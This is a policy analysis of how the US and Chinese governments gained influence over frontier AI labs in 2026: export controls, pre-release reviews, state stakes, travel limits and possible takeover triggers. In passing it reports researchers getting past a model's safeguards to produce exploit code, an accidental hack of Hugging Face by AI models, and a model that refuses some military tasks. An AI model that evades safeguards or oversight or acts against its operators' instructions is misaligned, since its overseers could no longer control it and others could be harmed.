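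The Pentagon gained wider rights to use other labs' models and, for now, a legal precedent that makes its next threat more believable, but it gained no part of Anthropic's lead. A designation excludes the lab, so enforcing it reduces the military's access to the lab's best models. Agencies that wanted Anthropic's newest technology got it by cooperating. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the designation in court, Anthropic was briefing officials on its Mythos model and giving government partners access to it, and Amodei was discussing joint work with the White House.

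## How did Washington gain a say over model releases in 2026?

While the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic over one contract, other parts of the government gained influence over when the leading labs could release their best models. This took about five weeks, from an order in early June that disclaimed any licensing requirement to the clearance of an OpenAI launch in early July. Congress passed no law giving officials this power, which rests on requests that labs have so far accepted and on a use of export controls that no court has tested.

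### Mythos and the voluntary review

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. The Information reports that the company shared it only with selected partners. Officials began developing a way to examine such models before release. Anthropic took part for about ten weeks, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a lab could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Officials could help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. According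 to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), the White House rejected a draft in May that had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

The order's section on model releases ends with a disclaimer that nothing "in this section" authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The disclaimer covers only that section, and a later one preserves every power that agencies already had by law, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing, and warns that a voluntary scheme would leave gaps if major developers stayed out or if 30 days was too short to find a model's dangers.

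### How an export control switched off a model at home

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either version.

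An export control can stop a release inside the United States because it also covers foreigners in the country, so a lab that does not know its users' nationalities could break the law whenever someone logs in. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Americans therefore lost access to Fable without officials having to forbid them to use it.

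This method is less effective against a lab that verifies each user's legal status, because that lab could keep serving Americans under the same order. But the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it could slow a lab's research as well as its sales.

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the letter to Anthropic and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026). An ordinary licence application also goes to the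 State, Defense and Energy departments.

### What Anthropic gave to get its models back

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* describes the bypass as access to Mythos's underlying capabilities. Anthropic disputes that because it found that every other model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

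Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, but it says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Kessler cited the same centre when a member of Congress asked who had assessed the risk. The government has not published its evidence, and the public record only weakly supports withdrawing a model that hundreds of millions of people could use.

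The controls lasted 18 days. On June 26 Commerce let Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the requirement for both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which is a much broader aim than repairing one flaw.

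For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic also committed to give officials expanded early access to the models and their safeguards, and to assign technical staff to work with government testers. It will set up teams for "shared government priorities" and provide a significant amount of compute for government testing and research. This episode won the government some of the lab's staff time and compute and an earlier look at its models, which the Pentagon's threats had not done, although Anthropic had already been offering some of this before June.

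### Could a lab challenge such an order?

A lab would have good arguments that the June order went beyond the law. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department told companies that using software remotely is not an export. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that current law does not cover it.

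The Commerce Department relied on two provisions. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It fits an AI model fairly well, but the government would still have to show that answering a foreigner's prompt is an export. The second targets military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, and the law firm Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using it against every foreign person.

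Getting a court to consider these arguments is harder. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A lab would have to claim that Commerce acted outside the powers Congress gave it, or that the order violated the Constitution. To argue free speech, it could cite *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, in which an appeals panel ruled in 1999 that export licensing of encryption code unlawfully restrained speech. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. Selling access to a model also resembles publishing less than posting code does.

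The only known lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued in Washington on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the export control act and the president's emergency economic powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to its law firm's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge ruled on the arguments.

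Delay helps the government in such a dispute, because a lab loses customers each week its model is offline and officials can lift an order before a court decides whether it was lawful. Anthropic had sued within a week of the Pentagon's supply chain designation, but this time it complied, called the order a misunderstanding and negotiated.

### OpenAI waits for clearance

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still restricted. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked the company to give the model to a small group of partners first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

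OpenAI agreed, and began a limited preview on June 26. It planned to start with 20 partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). In public, the company described a milder arrangement in which it gave officials names and received feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

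In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and objected to making it the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others. In OpenAI's own tests, its top model, Sol, fell short of the level of hacking ability the company calls critical. Sol found bugs in the software behind two popular browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack.

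The administration cleared the model for a broad launch on July 7, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and OpenAI released it two days later. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks (Fortune, 2026).

The public waited 13 days longer than OpenAI had originally planned. If the United States led China by around seven months, a delay that short hardly affects the lead, especially as the lab can keep using the model for its own research. The delay matters much more to the company, because American labs were overtaking one another within weeks. Officials who delay one lab's release can therefore change which firm has the best model on the market.

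### The unpublished framework and the Super Intelligence Force

In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework that the June order required, but did not publish it. In October Conner listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covered and whether it stopped labs from sharing them with foreign governments. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that by then the Commerce Department had managed reviews of top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

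In September, the heads of six AI developers also signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". On October 4 he announced a Super Intelligence Force to put the accord into practice. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic. The force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

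The force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It ordered a report from the president's science advisers on cyberattacks, biological risks and control of the models. Michael is to build a system for labs to report security breaches and other problems. The leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but they did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to Daws's *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026).

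The administration is divided over how closely to oversee AI labs. Curi reports that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have encouraged some oversight, while Michael and the investor David Sacks worry that it would slow development or protect the biggest labs from competition. But Michael has also said he would use export controls and other executive tools against labs that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. His two positions are compatible if his objection is to fixed rules, which bind officials as well as companies. Kupor similarly argued to Curi that static legislation would quickly become obsolete.

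On November 6 the Justice Department launched its own Super Intelligence Task Force. Its job is to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad", according to *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (Bonk, 2026). That suggests it will prosecute people who misuse or steal models rather than approve releases.

### Is this licensing in all but name?

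*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. Some on the right agree. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, has argued that the country has had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules since Mythos, according to Roytburg and Nolan. The think tank accepts that a government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It mainly fears secret favoritism, because no public rule would prevent officials from naming one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and refusing the other, or from holding back one lab's model while clearing a rival's.

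The administration can reply that it has created no legal duty to submit a model and no penalty for declining. OpenAI called its preview voluntary. The Anthropic case does not show the government punishing a lab for refusing a review, because Anthropic had let officials test Fable's safeguards for weeks before the launch. The controls followed a report of a flaw found afterwards.

That last fact does not help the administration much, because it means cooperation did not protect Anthropic. When a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next lab come forward, he answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A lab that hears this from the official who controls exports, and a similar warning from Michael, has to treat a request as almost an order.

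For the largest labs, "licensing" is therefore the more accurate word for how releases work in practice. Unlike a normal licensing system, though, this one has no criteria, deadlines or appeals that the public can see. It is also more fragile, because a lab willing to lose several weeks of sales might defeat the export control theory in court, leaving the government with little more than persuasion. On the Cairo Review's ladder of control, Washington reached visibility with the June 2 order and conditional permission ten days later.

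### Four bills that would put the power into law

Three of the main proposals in Congress would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None of the three would override stronger state laws. A bipartisan group introduced the fourth main proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, after OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone intending it, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. None of the four had become law by early December.

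| Bill | What it adds | Highest rung reached |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Tests and a power to block, but no binding federal safety standards | Conditional permission, for dangerous models only |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Government approval before any advanced model's release | Conditional permission, for every advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside labs, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Conditional permission, extending to development |
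| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security could order the shutdown of systems capable of "catastrophic harm" | Conditional permission, after release |

All four stop at the second rung. None would tie the labs into defense work or give the government shares in them. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest because its limit on capability growth would affect what a lab builds as well as what it sells. That limit could also shrink an American lead if foreign labs faced no such limit.

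The bills would give the government a much stronger legal basis for controlling releases. Officials could block a release directly rather than by restricting foreign users' access. The president would also be acting with authorization from Congress, which is when presidential power is strongest, according to Justice Jackson's separate opinion in the steel seizure case. Labs would benefit too if the final text included public criteria and a right to go to court. On the day it switched off Fable, Anthropic asked for a transparent process set by statute, and the Center for American Progress wants disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Even if Congress passed it at once, officials would have to rely on requests and export controls until the middle of 2028.

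## How could China take control of a Chinese lab's lead?

The Chinese government could take control of a lab's lead without owning the lab, mostly through powers it already uses. In 2026, officials undid the sale of an AI company to an American buyer, restricted foreign travel by leading researchers, and drafted rules on sending the most advanced models abroad. These measures keep people and technology inside China. There is much less evidence that officials decide what labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba's Qwen team build.

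Seizing a lab's weights would matter less in China than in the United States, because many Chinese labs publish theirs. For example, anyone can download Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights) (Chen and Gu, 2026, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*). To get more than the public already has, the government would need the lab's unreleased models, methods and staff.

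### Party organizations and small shareholdings

The Communist Party's rules call for a party organization in any workplace with at least three party members, and Chinese law requires companies to support the organization's activities. In state-owned companies, these organizations help make major decisions. In private ones, they have less formal power, but they give officials a way to pass on their wishes. There is no well-documented case of one changing an AI lab's research or releases. This may be because they rarely do so, or because the discussions stay private.

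Small state shareholdings are easier to trace. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint a director. The main recent case is DeepSeek, which raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in June 2026 in its first outside funding round. Most investors had to invest through a partnership run by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. The exception was a state AI investment fund, which bought shares directly and kept its votes, according to Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026), which relays a report by The Information.

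The fund invested 1 billion yuan, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026). That would buy only 0.25 percent of the company at its valuation of about 400 billion yuan. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that Liang led the round himself with about 20 billion yuan. Many people had expected a much larger state fund to lead it. The smaller fund cannot outvote Liang, and nobody has reported that it received a veto or a board seat.

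By November DeepSeek had raised more state money in a second funding round. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* says the investors include some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) names the state-owned phone companies China Mobile and China Telecom among them. The new investors share a vehicle that owns 17.3 percent of DeepSeek. China Mobile supplied about 7.7 percent of the vehicle's money, which gives it an indirect stake in DeepSeek of roughly 1.3 percent.

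The state's investment may be meant mainly to promote Chinese chips rather than to control DeepSeek. Zhang (2026), in *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different*, argues that the AI fund wants DeepSeek to design its models for Chinese chips, which would increase demand for those chips and draw other developers to them. DeepSeek has already worked closely with the chipmaker Huawei on its V4 models. Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, calls the wider system "platform state capitalism", in which the government attracts companies with subsidies, regulates how they deal with one another, and makes it hard for them to leave.

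### Registration and data law

Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to assess their models' security and register them with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Chinese officials therefore have a say before a chatbot is released. US officials gained a say only in 2026, and only informally.

A separate requirement to register some technology transfers in advance took effect on October 16, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), citing an account affiliated with state television, reports that within a week DeepSeek and another lab, MiniMax, had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas.

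Data law gives the regulator a reason to examine how a lab operates. In September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration was reportedly investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' queries to Anthropic's Claude. Such an inquiry has an ordinary purpose, since users may not want a foreign company to see their questions, but it can also show officials how a lab gets its training data.

China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires companies and citizens to support state intelligence work. Lawyers disagree about how much the state can demand under it, but a lab asked for unreleased weights would have little chance of resisting in court.

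### Compute and procurement

Chinese officials describe their approach with the slogan "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". In *China's Approach to AI*, Yu (2026) explains that the state builds this stage by planning power stations and data centres together and, since 2022, by promoting computing hubs in western provinces where land and electricity are cheap. State and private companies then compete to use and profit from this infrastructure.

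The government also organizes the use of scarce chips for training. *China's AI development model*, an analysis by the German research institute MERICS, says the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory brings companies and researchers together to pool resources for large models. US limits on chip sales give the government more leverage, because a lab that cannot buy enough chips has more reason to accept conditions for using state compute. A company as large as Alibaba, however, has its own data centres.

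The clearest procurement cases concern chips. Yu describes purchasing rules and informal guidance that push state-linked data centres away from Nvidia and toward Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. This pressure affects labs indirectly, because a model that runs badly on Chinese chips becomes harder to sell to state customers.

Cheng (2025) found that local governments rely more on financial support than on orders to bring AI companies into line with national goals. Cheng also questions the common belief that Chinese AI companies gain unlimited access to government data by working for the state. Legal and institutional limits apply, and companies often have good reasons to use other data.

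### Keeping people and companies in China

China can stop a lab's staff from leaving the country, which the US government cannot do. Since early 2026 it has restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. By September some executives' spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

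New rules that took effect on September 15 let officials ban people from leaving China if they break technology export regulations or endanger "industrial or technological security". Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that officials can define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026), so the rules could cover a researcher who has only discussed a job with a foreign lab.

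Manus, a maker of AI agents, shows that a company cannot always escape Beijing's control by moving abroad. Its founders started it in China in 2022, then moved it to Singapore in mid-2025 and laid off staff in China. Meta bought it that December for $2 billion. In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase, and in August Manus told users it was becoming independent again, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). The order gave the Chinese state no shares in Manus, but it showed other founders that a Singapore address would not protect them.

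Officials also considered stricter limits on the models themselves. Potkin (2026), in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, reports that the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and the lab Z.ai in the weeks before July 7 and discussed limiting foreign access to advanced models, including unreleased ones, treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences, and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a graded system in which developers of basic open-source tools would only have to notify officials, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay private or inside China.

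The draft export rules that followed on October 16 were milder for most users. They would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents built for defense or critical infrastructure, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026). The government could also restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size. But foreigners could still use such models through websites and apps, and open-source releases would get automatic licences.

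The Chinese draft regulates the transfer of the technology but not its use. The US Commerce Department did nearly the reverse to Anthropic in June, when it treated a foreigner's use of a model as an export. Under the Chinese draft, a closed lab could keep earning money from foreign customers while its weights stayed in China. Officials could later stop open releases by ending the automatic licences. The draft fits the argument Webster (2026) made in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not settled the balance between them.

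### Are the labs already state instruments?

Some analysts think private ownership of Chinese labs means little. *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s New National System*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, calls the companies "nominally private" and argues that new laws offer them funding and support on the state's conditions. Johnson (2025), also published by Jamestown, describes state institutions, elite labs and companies as parts of one "new national system" for advanced AI, with official milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Chinese state media sometimes use similar language, as when Chen and Gu call Kimi K3 a member of the "China team" in the state newspaper Global Times.

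But national plans and newspaper slogans are weak evidence of who runs a lab from day to day. Liang spent about $3 billion of his own money partly to keep control of DeepSeek, which suggests that ownership brings some power. The labs also compete for staff and customers, and provinces compete to attract them. The exit controls are stronger evidence for the analysts' view, because they prevent a founder from freely selling a company or taking its technology abroad. Chinese labs seem to have real freedom over research and products, while the state tightly controls what leaves the country.

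### When would Beijing go further?

The Cairo Review argues that China has little need to seize its labs because it can already steer them. The essay compares this control to an exoskeleton, a frame the state builds around the companies out of compute, purchasing, technical standards and required evaluations. It lists five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures:

1. One lab or model becomes strategically indispensable and its owners resist state guidance.
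2. A model causes a major safety or political incident, such as a serious cyberattack or a flow of sensitive information that censors cannot contain.
3. War or an acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to compute.
4. American or allied labs cross a dangerous capability threshold while China depends on private firms whose incentives differ from the state's.
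5. Leading labs escape state control of compute by using foreign data centres, cloud services or capital.

The essay considers an American breakthrough perhaps the most important of these. Anthropic's Mythos was a partial test. Two of Potkin's sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use the model against China, and the founder of the cybersecurity company 360 called for a Chinese Mythos. The government held meetings and drafted export rules but did not take over a lab. That supports The Cairo Review's prediction that even in a crisis Beijing would begin with tighter licensing, mandatory government access, controlled compute, partnerships with state companies and direct instructions to managers.

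China would resort to formal seizure only if those measures failed or one company became both central and unmanageable. It could do so under a 2010 law that lets the government requisition civilian property, with compensation, once it has ordered a national defense mobilization.

### How heavy control could weaken a lab

The Cairo Review warns that a nationalized Chinese lab could fall behind even with plenty of state compute, because it could lose its best researchers, work more slowly and spend its time satisfying officials. Gradual control carries the same risk, because each new approval requirement may seem reasonable, but together they make the lab a worse place to work.

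Travel limits could have this effect before any lab is nationalized. The Bloomberg report concluded that ambitious specialists might have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers, before they become important enough to restrict. The state would then keep its established experts but lose some of their successors. Those who stayed might also lose touch with ideas from abroad. Li, a Singapore-based analyst, warned in CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) that with less movement between countries, "the tacit layer" stops moving, meaning the know-how that isn't written down.

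Recruits from abroad may not fill the gap. China still has trouble attracting foreign AI researchers despite a visa for scientists and generous grants, according to The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Its domestic supply is much stronger. Yu writes that half of the world's top AI researchers in 2025 were born in China, so the country could lose many people and still staff several strong labs. A single lab that lost the team behind its lead would have a harder time recovering.

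### Different starting points

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign sale of an AI company | Forced Meta to give up Manus | Can also block or undo foreign purchases |
| Researchers leaving the country | Some need permission | No comparable power over citizens |
| Model releases | Registration required by law | Requests, backed by the threat of export controls |
| State shareholding | Small voting stake in DeepSeek | No stake in a frontier lab |
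| Military and intelligence use | Little evidence of deep involvement by labs | Labs supply models and staff |
| Court challenges | Security reviews of foreign investment are final | Anthropic won one case and lost another |

China has more authority over its labs than the United States has over its own, but the United States has involved its labs more in military and intelligence work. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in military programmes, but a US official alleged in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because the army can download an open model without asking the lab for help.

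The two governments are also likely to make different mistakes. According to the Cairo Review, Beijing may gradually control its labs too tightly, while Washington may leave its own alone until a crisis forces a rushed and legally doubtful intervention. The US measures of June 2026 already partly fit that description.

### How each side may misread the other

American officials could conclude from the travel permits, the state's votes in DeepSeek and the talk of a "China team" that Chinese labs are military projects presented as civilian ones. The Pentagon's threats against Anthropic could likewise convince Chinese officials that the US government will not let a private company's principles limit the government's use of AI. Analysts in both countries already reason this way, according to The Cairo Review, which says Chinese analysts also point to Anthropic engineers working inside the National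 Security Agency.

Both readings have some basis. The agency's reported use of Mythos against Chinese networks is close to what Beijing fears. But it is a mistake to treat every measure as part of one military plan. Commerce restricted Fable after a report of a flaw in its safeguards, though Chinese officials could easily see the order as the government restricting access to a weapon. The Chinese commerce ministry called its October draft routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Abroad, AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presented the same draft as a move in the competition with Washington.

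These readings can reinforce each other. If Beijing sees American limits on releasing AI models as military preparation, it has a reason to keep its own best models at home. Officials in Washington may then take that secrecy as proof of a Chinese military project and tighten their control over American labs. American lab leaders can add to the problem when they compare AI to nuclear weapons. They may only want to stress its dangers, but The Cairo Review argues that Beijing can hear such comparisons as statements of US government intent.

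Chan reported in October that the two governments were discussing a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system could keep either side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not show who controls the other side's labs. Both governments have been making that harder to see. Washington keeps its model tests and release framework secret, and Beijing conducts much of its supervision in private meetings.

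## What would trigger a takeover?

A US lab is most likely to end up in state ownership if it collapses financially, because its owners would then want a buyer. The dangers people usually cite as reasons for nationalization, such as an alarming new model or a Chinese breakthrough, have so far led officials to ask for earlier access, restrict releases or change suppliers. None of those dangers has fully materialized, though, so this record is weak evidence of what a government would do in a catastrophe.

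The Cairo Review lists four possible triggers for a US takeover: a model that crosses a dangerous capability threshold, a training run that officials learn of too late, military dependence on a model, and a shock from a rival state. Theft of a model's weights, a lab's refusal to obey an order, a disaster caused by AI, or a lab running out of money could also trigger one.

### A dangerous capability threshold

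Any government with no say over who uses a model would worry if that model could find unknown software flaws, make biological weapons easier to build, or carry out long research projects alone. The Cairo Review argues that the case for state control is strongest when the lab itself says general release would be unsafe, because the lab has then accepted that some models are too consequential to treat as ordinary products.

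Anthropic did this with Mythos in April 2026. The government responded with a voluntary review scheme, followed by 18 days of export controls on two later models. According to an essay in the Cairo Review, officials, intelligence agencies, cloud companies and labs appear to have improvised that decision. The essay predicts that the confusion will lead to demands for clearer powers over releases.

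A government would not need to own a lab to use those powers, since it can control who uses a model by controlling its release. The case for a takeover is stronger if the model is dangerous before anyone outside the lab has used it. One example would be a model that could improve itself without human oversight. Lichtenberg reports that in June, Anthropic warned its systems might soon be able to do this. Anthropic and OpenAI asked Congress for more safeguards, but the administration put no new limits on what labs could develop.

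### A jump that officials discover too late

Officials who learn of a breakthrough from the news, or who cannot test it themselves, may decide they need their own people inside the lab. The Fable episode was a mild version of this. Government testers had examined the model before its launch, but officials learned of its flaw from Amazon and responded with the export controls.

The government could still face a larger surprise, because a lab could use a much stronger model for its own research for months without telling anyone. Biden's reporting rule is gone, and the June 2026 review is voluntary and concerns models that a lab is preparing to share. Even the voluntary testing is politically delicate. The Cairo Review notes that the Commerce Department published a page announcing that xAI, Google and Microsoft had joined its evaluations, then soon took it down.

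If officials learn about a model late, the obvious remedy is mandatory reporting, which is inexpensive and which the government has already tried. They would have reason to go further if they believed a lab had deliberately hidden a model from them.

### Military dependence on a model

An army that plans operations with a private company's model will want the power to override the company's rules and a guarantee that the company cannot withdraw the model. The Pentagon, which relied heavily on Claude in the Iran war, has tried to protect itself with "any lawful use" terms and by bringing in Anthropic's competitors.

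Dependence also gives the military a reason to be careful. It needs the next model as well as the current one, and a hostile takeover could drive away the people who would build it. A military with several suppliers can manage if it loses one, but if only one lab could do a vital job, the pressure to secure that lab would be much greater. Even then, the government would probably try long contracts, on-site government staff and reserved compute before buying the lab.

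### A shock from a rival state

The Cairo Review describes three kinds of shock: a Chinese breakthrough, a large loophole that lets China use chips abroad, and evidence that a rival has integrated frontier models into its military or intelligence systems in a threatening way. Any of them could persuade officials that the United States can no longer let its labs compete with one another.

The nearest example of a trigger came in January 2025, when the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model close to the best American ones. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day, and Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. That April his administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then allowed them again within months, but it did not tighten its control over American labs.

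Fear of China can even loosen government control of AI labs. In May 2026, Trump called off the signing of an order on frontier models. *Read Trump's unsigned AI executive order* reports that he worried the order might slow the country's efforts to beat China. He signed a revised version on June 2. As long as officials think private labs are the fastest way to stay ahead, a Chinese advance gives them a reason to leave the labs alone. They would see it as a reason for a takeover only if they decided that the labs were losing or that war was close.

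### Theft of a model's weights

A rival that stole a leading model's weights would immediately gain what might have taken it months to build. Officials could then argue that a company unable to protect its model should not be left in charge of it. The publicly known cases have involved stolen trade secrets and an alleged recording device, and the government has responded with prosecutions and offers to help vet staff. In the *AI 2027* story, China steals a model, and the White House sends military and intelligence personnel to strengthen the lab's security but does not buy the lab.

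Moving weights into government hands might not make them safer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) points out that intruders breached the Energy Department's systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence got into the department's business networks in 2020, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a site that makes most of the non-nuclear parts for US nuclear weapons. Most of these intrusions are old, and they don't show that labs are more secure, but they weaken the claim that a federal takeover would fix the security problem. Imposing security standards on labs seems more sensible.

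### A lab that refuses an order

A refusal can lead to escalation because each gain falls short of what the government wanted. In jhallard's invented scenario, officials first obtain an existing model on their own terms. It soon falls behind its competitors, so they demand the newest one. That model has learned to refuse some military tasks, so they order the lab to retrain it. Officials who set out only to change a contract are by then directing the lab's research.

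The real dispute of 2026 stopped near the bottom of that ladder. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic and still get comparable models from labs that accepted its terms. The choice would have been much harder if Anthropic had been far ahead, or if all the leading labs had refused together.

### A disaster caused by AI

A deadly attack or accident could change opinion in Congress within days. It could also change judges' minds, since some justices who ruled against Truman in 1952 left room for stronger presidential action in a grave emergency. Nobody knows how large the disaster would have to be. Ackerman attacks Anthropic for proposing, by his account, that regulators block a model once it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. California's frontier AI law uses the same number to define catastrophic risk. A government might react to far fewer deaths if the victims were on live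 television, or if the model had acted against its makers' instructions.

The closest event so far, the accidental hack of Hugging Face, killed no one and led to the proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

After a disaster, the public would be more likely to demand a halt to the technology than government ownership of it. Ownership would also make officials responsible for the next accident. Within about ten weeks of the September 11, 2001 attacks, Congress took airport security screening away from private contractors but left the airlines in private hands. The equivalent for AI would be a federal takeover of safety testing or data centre security.

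### A lab that runs out of money

If a lab is failing, its owners may ask the government for help, and the government can demand shares in return without a fight in court. Under the other triggers, the government would be taking the lab from owners who want to keep it. The lab's failure could also hurt other companies, because cloud providers have built data centres relying on its promises to rent them. In jhallard's scenario, officials rescue the lab for that reason and also demand more classified work from it.

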